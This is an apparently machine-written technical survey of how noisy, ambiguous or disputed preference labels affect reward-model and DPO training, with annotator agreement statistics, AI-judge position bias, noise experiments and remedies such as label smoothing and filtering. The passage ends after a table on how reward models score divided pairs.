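# Noisy and ambiguous preference labels in alignment training: label smoothing, adaptive margins and multi-model voting

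## Preference labels and the losses trained on them

Developers of language models use preference labels to teach a model which answers people prefer. A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt is better. The prompt and its two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected, form a preference pair, and a training set may hold tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Many labels are wrong, nearly arbitrary, or disputed among the people who gave them, yet the standard training methods treat every label as certain. Researchers have proposed softening the labels (label smoothing), requiring a larger difference in score for clearer pairs (adaptive margins), and having several models vote on which labels to distrust (multi-model voting). These methods change either the pairs or the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes.

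Preference training follows pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it trains on example answers. Comparisons are useful at this point because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The annotator preferred a response that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over one that read "Jacob Zuma".

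### Making a preference pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version of human labelling. The team took prompts from real chat logs, generated two responses to each with different models from a pool of 17, and had three to five people compare each pair independently. Annotators chose among seven options: either response much better, better or slightly better, or neither valid. The team kept the three closest ratings for each pair, discarded the pair if those ratings were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Pairs whose average rounded to zero counted as ties and were excluded from reward-model training. This process reduced up to five opinions to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, which hid most of the disagreement among annotators.

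An AI judge can label preferences for less money than human annotators. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a general-purpose language model instructions and two numbered responses, then read the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order of presentation biases such judges. This yields a soft label, for example 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Rounding it to 1 and 0 gives an ordinary hard label, which no longer shows that the judge was nearly undecided.

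Preference labels for recent models come from both people and other models. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes over 200,000 pairs judged by a frontier language model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 pairs. An in-house reward model scored the writing responses, and people annotated the pairs that test instruction-following. For *Ministral 3* (2026), the developers sampled two responses from the model during training, had a second model estimate the probability that each was better, and trained on those probabilities instead of hard labels.

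### From labels to scores

Both common training routes rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in score. Training depends on the score gap g, which is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

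On the older route, developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) = −log σ(g)

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded label. It is 0.13 when the response labelled as preferred scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

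In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this training. The divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy. This penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful, and β sets its strength.

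Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The objective just described has an exact solution, π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference policy:

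DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), β times the log-ratio of policy to reference policy serves as the score, and the loss is again −log σ(g). With β = 0.1, the value used in *Index SLM Technical Report*, a gap of g = 2 means that training has raised the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Spread over a few hundred tokens, this is a small change at each token. Since both routes minimise the same function of g, most of what follows about bad labels applies to both.

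### How hard each label pulls

Training adjusts the model along the gradient of the loss, and the derivative of −log σ(g) with respect to g is −σ(−g). Every pair therefore pushes its own gap upward with weight σ(−g), which equals one minus the probability the model already gives to the recorded label. In DPO the full gradient for a pair is

−β σ(−g) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and σ(−g) scales the size of this update. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weighting important because a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate.

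This weighting concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly, which is sensible when the labels are correct but harmful when they are wrong. Suppose the model has correctly learnt that A beats B by 2, but B is labelled as the chosen response. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses is then −2, and the pair gets a weight of σ(2) = 0.88. A correctly labelled pair with a gap of +2 gets a weight of only 0.12. The ratio is e², so it takes more than seven correct labels to offset the wrong one, or about 55 if A beats B by 4. The weight on a wrong label rises towards 1 as the model learns the real ordering better.

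Wrong labels do not necessarily teach the model the wrong order. Suppose nine in ten labels are right in a large group of similar pairs, and the model can learn only what the pairs have in common. The opposing pulls of the right and wrong labels balance where 0.9 · σ(−g) = 0.1 · σ(g). The gap g is then log 9, or about 2.2, and the model still ranks the responses correctly. Wrong labels become a problem once the model can tell the pairs apart.

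### Why the gap never stops growing

Most pairs have one hard label and no opposing label to balance it. The weight σ(−g) falls to 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and to 0.000045 at a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimises the loss. A large network can keep widening the gap on an individual pair by fitting details specific to that pair. On a mislabelled pair, this means raising the gap from −2 past zero until the model has memorised the wrong label and reproduces it with confidence. With a target below 1, as in label smoothing, the loss is minimised at a finite gap.

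*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons put the fitted gap between the first two scores close to its true value. The single comparison favours the first response with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27, and in either case the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. If it favours the third, a policy that maximises the fitted scores chooses that response, even though its true score is 0. Pairs in real preference data typically have much closer to one comparison than 1,000.

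Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite gap in DPO also drives the policy's probability for the rejected response to zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty meant to hold the policy near its starting point then no longer does so. This can happen even when preferences in the population are not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and the data will then look unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that the reward-model route is safer in practice, because developers regularise reward models and leave them somewhat underfitted, which keeps the scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection.

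Zhu and colleagues observe that a reward model's loss on test data can worsen after one epoch, a single pass through the training set. The usual precaution is to stop training early. This works to the extent that networks learn general patterns before they overfit to noisy examples, a point Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make in *When Human Preferences Flip* to motivate their own method. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a second epoch sometimes helps. Eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had gone through the data twice. Both findings can hold because test loss penalizes overconfidence on the pairs a model gets wrong, whereas accuracy measures only whether the order is right. Test loss can therefore worsen while accuracy improves.

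### Mistakes, near-ties and real disagreement

A flipped label reverses the true preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a probable example, in which a user asks how to study efficiently for a test and "That's a tough one" is labeled as better than a paragraph of sound advice. The paper also gives an example of an ambiguous pair, whose responses are so close in quality that the model can learn little from either label. A user wants help with a running routine, and the two responses are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

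Diverging preferences, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Diverging Preferences*, are disagreements between annotators who want different things. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. An annotator who likes thorough answers and one who likes short answers will label this pair differently without either making a mistake.

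*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) formally defines two of these cases. In ε-mislabelled data, each correct label flips with probability ε, the flip rate. In ω-uncertain data, the better response is labelled as preferred with probability σ(true gap/ω). A larger ω moves this probability closer to 0.5 for every pair, and pairs with a small true gap are the closest. The two kinds of noise interact, because flips have less effect on labels that are already uncertain. If a fraction p of labels would favour a response before any flipping, the fraction afterwards is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.2, flipping lowers a clear preference of 0.95 to 0.77 but leaves an even split of 0.5 unchanged.

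Label counts alone cannot show why the labels on a pair differ. Suppose 60 of 100 labels favour response A over response B. Every annotator may have been nearly indifferent, 60 may have firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B, or all may have preferred A and 40 chosen B by mistake. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of 0.41 in all three cases, but a small gap is right only if the annotators were nearly indifferent. If 40 made mistakes, the gap should be large, and if the annotators have different preferences, no single gap describes them all. With only one label per pair, we cannot observe even the 60–40 split.

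The distribution of flips matters as much as their number. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label flips at the same rate, below one half. The fraction above can then be rewritten as ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which exceeds one half exactly when p does. Uniform flips therefore weaken the evidence without reversing it, and enough data can recover the true order. Xu and colleagues reject the assumption as ungrounded and let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. They estimate it from the length of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) and the scores, because they reason that annotators err more often on long or difficult text. Variable flips can be much worse than uniform ones. If annotators usually miss a kind of subtle error in long answers, the flip rate for those pairs passes one half, and collecting more such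 labels makes the model more confidently wrong.

### What it means to generalise

The most direct test is accuracy on held-out correct labels, meaning the share of new pairs, similar to the training pairs, to which the model gives a positive gap. Im and Li prove their results about the error rate, which is one minus this accuracy. Errors in the test labels distort the score. If 20% of the labels are flipped uniformly at random, a perfect model scores 80%. If the errors are systematic, a model that has learnt them can outscore one that has learnt the correct preferences.

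New kinds of prompts are a harder test of a reward model's accuracy. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, mostly unreleased ones from real users, across six areas including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, though part of that drop must come from the format, since random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

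The policy is the model users interact with, and its quality is distinct from the reward model's accuracy. Experimenters usually measure policy quality by win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Theorists such as Chowdhury and colleagues use the shortfall in average true reward against the best achievable policy. Reward-model accuracy predicts policy quality only loosely. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results when the reward model picked the best of 16 sampled responses. In 17 PPO runs, however, benchmark score was mostly unrelated to policy quality. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy when the two were built on different base models.

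Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is very slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. A remedy for noisy labels changes the size of the gaps between scores as well as their sign, so it can raise the reward model's accuracy without improving the policy.

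## How noisy preference labels are and how much harm the noise does

Nobody knows what share of the labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, because the true preferences behind them aren't recorded. Developers can estimate this share from how often two annotators agree. To measure how much harm wrong labels do, researchers start with labels they trust, corrupt a known share of them and compare the resulting models.

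### How often people agree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on about 63% of some 320 pairs from the company's early preference data. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. However, the team had already discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference, which should have removed many near-ties.

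For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3), so the screening probably did not raise agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, found 72% agreement among annotators. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest.

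More recent agreement rates are not much higher. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human agreement approached 80% on 300 sampled prompts. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged responses against a written criterion for each item, but 15% of the samples were still dropped because the annotators reached no consensus. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing among four options were unanimous on 39% of items, and two of the three agreed on another 53%. Pairs of annotators agreed about 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

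Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. Crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone.

Some of the disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), not far from the 50% expected from a coin toss.

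### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two annotators each get it wrong independently with probability e. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If a is the agreement rate, the smaller root for the error rate is e = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2. Anthropic's 63% agreement gives e ≈ 0.25, and OpenAI's 72.6% gives e ≈ 0.16. The formula also applies to one person asked twice, as long as the second answer does not depend on the first. In that case, 68.0% agreement gives 0.20 and 58.6% gives 0.29.

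The two annotators may have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, in which case the relation becomes 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). If Anthropic's researchers erred on 16% of pairs, their 63% agreement with the crowd workers implies that the workers erred on about 31%. If the researchers never erred, the workers' rate was 37%. A single agreement figure is therefore compatible with quite a wide range of label quality.

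Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing dead links. Two workers misled by the same link would agree with each other and both be wrong. AI annotators probably share more errors than people do, since many of them were trained on similar text. In *TaP*, they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 5% if their errors were independent. Shared errors raise agreement, so the true rate could be much higher.

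### Toss-ups, and what repeated labels add

Ambiguous pairs also invalidate the inference. Suppose annotators never err on clear pairs and choose at random on ambiguous ones. Agreement of 72.6% would then mean that 55% of the pairs are ambiguous and the other 45% are all labeled correctly. The formula would give a 16% error rate for every pair, although no pair has that rate.

More generally, if the error rate varies from pair to pair and has mean ē, then ē(1 − ē) = (1 − a)/2 + Var(e). Any variation therefore raises the mean above the value the formula gives for a constant error rate. In the toss-up case the mean is 27%, if we assume that a toss-up has a hidden right answer. The difference between toss-ups and errors on clear pairs matters for training because only the latter teach the model something false.

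A third label per pair does not separate these explanations. With three annotators and two options, agreement between pairs of annotators fixes how often all three agree, and at 72.6% both explanations predict unanimity on 59% of pairs. Five labels do separate them:

| Split among five annotators | Every label wrong with probability 0.16 | 55% toss-ups, the rest flawless |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 41% | 49% |
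| 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3–2 | 19% | 34% |

Isolated dissent points to slips, and even splits point to toss-ups or to people who want different things.

Collecting several labels per pair also makes the final label more accurate if the errors are slips. Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels and saw agreement with the researchers rise from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority vote would cut the annotators' error rate from about 17% to 7.5% and raise agreement to 78%. If all the disagreement came from toss-ups, the majority would be as arbitrary as a single label and agreement would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction, though pairs with a mild but real preference would also produce some of the rise. The researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed with each other,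 which suggests either that their disagreements were also slips or that discussion makes people conform. The team still usually collected one label per pair, because it preferred more pairs to better labels.

### How often AI judges reverse themselves

A second label is easy to get from an AI judge, and the most informative way to get one is to swap the order of the responses. The order doesn't affect which response is better, so if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If the judge has to pick a winner and its verdict changes for a fraction r of the pairs, then at least r/2 of all its verdicts are wrong. This lower bound can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

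Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, showed four LLM judges 1,200 pairs of news summaries in both orders. The pairs were deliberately hard, with summaries close in length and content. When the judges couldn't call a tie, they reversed their verdicts on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. One of the two verdicts in each reversal must be wrong, so at least 12% to 27% of all verdicts were wrong. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article to the other end of the prompt reversed the bias. Allowing ties and adding a reflection step together reduced the disagreement between orders by 44–65%.

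Ordinary randomness cannot explain the highest reversal rates. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two simple models of a judge. A judge that picks the response it prefers with probability p each time reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the disagreement formula again and never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first response with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. A Gemma judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first response about 88% of the time. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) reversed on fewer than half of pairs, and below 50% the rate alone is not enough to tell noise from a milder position bias.

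Newer and stronger judges also change their verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro on 54% to 79%, depending on the experiment and the question. Both could declare ties, so some of the mismatches are a tie in one order and a preference in the other. Verdicts change much less when the same call is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied between identical runs at rates of roughly 3% to 8% per prompt.

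Judges reverse their decisions most often when they are unsure. *FrontierFinance* (2026) had three judges decide which of two finance questions was harder, which is a different task from comparing responses. Individual judges reversed their decisions on 11% to 21% of pairs. Their consensus reversed on 28% of the lowest-confidence calls and 2% of the highest-confidence calls.

Swapping the order of two responses doesn't detect biases that are unrelated to order. A judge that always chose the longer response would make the same choice after every swap and look perfectly reliable. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of the summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons with a decided outcome; afterwards it won 57%.

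Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published noise rates for all three kinds of labeller in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Most fall between 20% and 40%:

| Labeller | Data | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
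| AI judges | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

The figures in the table are rates of disagreement with a reference label, and the reference labels come largely from people, who also make mistakes. If a reward model disagrees with human labels on 27% of pairs and the two err independently at the same rate, each is wrong on only 16%. The figures therefore probably overstate the labellers' error rates, though errors that a labeller shares with the reference have the opposite effect, because they don't show up as disagreement.

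### What added noise does to a policy

To measure the harm, Gao and colleagues needed error-free labels, so they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned either to summarise Reddit posts or to continue Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The researchers sampled eight responses from it for each prompt and grouped them at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted the labels and trained the policy on them with DPO. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained policy's response above the starting policy's.

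They corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise uses the formula for ω-uncertain data with γ in place of ω, σ(true gap/γ), so most of its errors fall on pairs with a small true gap. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before comparing them, much as an imperfect reward model would. For each kind, they adjusted the settings until the share of wrong labels reached a target between 5% and 50%.

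Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above one half, and made the model worse only when the labels were completely random. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. Win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a heavy one, so it may hide that errors on close pairs do less harm.

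The steepening makes sense for uniform flips, which multiply each preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε and so weaken the evidence without reversing it as long as ε is below one half. This factor is 0.8 at 10% noise, 0.6 at 20%, 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the loss takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is roughly 3 times as many at 20% noise, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

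Gao and colleagues then tried two standard forms of regularisation. Raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty, did not offset the noise and sometimes made the policy worse. Raising dropout, the share of network units switched off at random during training, was clearly harmful. Neither method distinguishes correct labels from incorrect ones, so both methods limit what the policy learns from all labels.

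Filtering worked better for some kinds of noise. The researchers computed the large model's confidence in each pair, σ(score gap), and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed over half the data but consistently improved the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It didn't help with random noise, because random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter evidently used only the size of the gap. Checking the gap's direction against the label as well would have caught every flip. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance under every kind of noise.

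The summarisation data at 20% stochastic noise, where γ = 0.9, illustrates why the first result holds. A pair with a true gap of 0.2 is mislabelled 44% of the time, while a pair with a gap of 3 is mislabelled only 3% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs with gaps above 1.39, which are mislabelled at most 18% of the time.

This test favours filtering, since the filter used the same model that defined the truth. In practice, developers have only imperfect scores. When Stiennon and colleagues filtered human labels by the annotators' stated confidence, reward-model accuracy generally fell, because the less confident labels still helped, though less than the others.

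### Why reward models seem to tolerate more

Label noise appears to reduce a reward model's accuracy less than a policy's win rate. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels uniformly at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance on both held-out pairs and RewardBench barely changes until 30–40% of labels are flipped.

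With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's peak were 70%, keeping 90% of it would mean an accuracy of 63% and the loss of about a third of its advantage over guessing. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 78.9% of its peak on Anthropic's data. With the same 70% peak, that would mean an accuracy of 55% and the loss of nearly three-quarters of the advantage.

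Label noise lowers a model's confidence before it lowers its accuracy. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5, as the formula for uniform flips predicts. With 30% of labels flipped, a response that 95% of clean labels would favour is favoured by only 68% of the noisy ones, and no probability above 0.7 is justified for any pair. This drop alone doesn't reduce accuracy, because a prediction of 0.68 counts as correct just as 0.95 does.

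Label noise can improve calibration by making an overconfident reward model less confident. For models trained on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled pairs, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on RewardBench fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped, because the original models had been overconfident. But Razin and colleagues proved that smaller gaps between reward scores can slow policy training, so a reward model that stays accurate under noise does not guarantee an equally good policy.

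The experiments also start from different places. Gao and colleagues began with labels that were correct by definition, while Shen and colleagues added flips to real labels that already contained errors. Independent errors combine as

total = existing · (1 − added) + added · (1 − existing)

because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 25% of the labels are already wrong and researchers flip 30%, the total is 0.25 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.75 = 0.40. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% existing noise for Anthropic's data, so a "30%" test on it is really a test at about 40%, where Gao and colleagues found the steep part of the curve. That may be why the worst result in Shen and colleagues' experiment came from this dataset. They noticed themselves that confidence collapsed faster on it than on most of the others, and took this as a sign of noisier labels.

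### When more data can cancel the noise

Im and Li prove conditions under which flipped labels do almost no harm. They study a simplified task in which the model reads a prompt and chooses between two one-token answers. Half the prompts call for one answer and half for the other. The model represents each prompt as a vector, and the theory assumes that the vectors for each half cluster around their own direction, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly, a bell curve on the surface of a sphere). How easy the task is depends on the angle between the two directions and on a concentration γ, which measures how tightly the vectors cluster (and is unrelated to the noise setting γ in Gao and colleagues' experiment). Training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

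If the angle is large enough, the error rate on new prompts is, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in this bound. It enters through a condition: ε must stay below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N), where N is the number of training examples. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 shrinks the square root from 0.083 to 0.011, so with enough data the guarantee reaches flip rates close to one half. For loosely clustered data, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same penalty as in the simple averaging argument.

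The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on γ. With d = 512, the exponential factor is about 0.00004 for γ = 0.5 but 0.47 for γ = 0.125, which is too large to guarantee much.

Im and Li tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B with statements that express or reject a particular trait. They chose this data because it is cleaner than ordinary preference datasets, then flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's representations of the two kinds of statement are far apart. It soon began to fall almost linearly for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they are closer together. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated less. Im and Li therefore suggest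 measuring this separation before training and using a noise-robust method if it is small.

Applying these statements to ordinary preference pairs is a large extrapolation, because the theory has a single direction separating right from wrong answers, while real pairs differ in many ways at once. Im and Li also expect the result to hold when flip rates differ between examples, using the average rate. That seems safe only if the rates are unrelated to content. An annotator who is usually wrong about one kind of answer shifts the boundary for that kind, even if the average rate is low.

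A larger experiment supports the idea that noise slows learning without changing its general course. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and used its labels on M comparisons to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For each test prompt, they sampled up to 8,192 responses, kept the one the small model scored highest, and measured how much the true score improved. The best achievable improvement was roughly a constant plus a term that grew in proportion to √(log M).

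Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. The same curve still fitted, though the share of variation it explained (R²) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They suspect that the pattern takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy. Their theory gives the same upper limit with and without noise, σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is here the spread of true scores, K is the KL divergence allowed from the reference policy, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Noise affects only the constant in the lower limit.

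A good fit doesn't show how high the curve is, so the curve could fit just as well if a model trained on noisy labels earned noticeably less reward at every M. The shape does suggest that losing some effective data does little harm once the dataset is large, because multiplying M by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. But the labels in this experiment were wrong mostly on close pairs, and each error was independent of the others. A judge that prefers longer responses repeats the same mistake across many pairs, and adding more of its labels does not average that mistake out.

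## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

An error rate assumes there is a right answer, but there is none when annotators want different things. To find out how common such diverging preferences are, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets, which dataset builders usually merge into one label before release. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and either marked one response as significantly or slightly better or called the pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

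They then selected every pair on which annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one annotator had a significant preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The rule includes opposed labels whatever their cause, so "divided pairs" is a safer name than "diverging preferences" until someone establishes why the annotators disagreed.

### What annotators disagree about

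Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs per dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
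|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
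| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described the server's strengths in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In an example of the "errors" class, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response recommended Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither algorithm finds a generator, so the annotators had to choose between two wrong answers.

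Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or an unclear prompt influences over 75% of the disagreements. This figure is less certain than it looks, because they inferred the causes by reading the pairs. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so finding such a difference does not prove that it caused a disagreement. The samples were also small, and even with 100 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

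### How reward models score divided pairs

To see how reward models treat these pairs after training, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. For held-out pairs, the table gives the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

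| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
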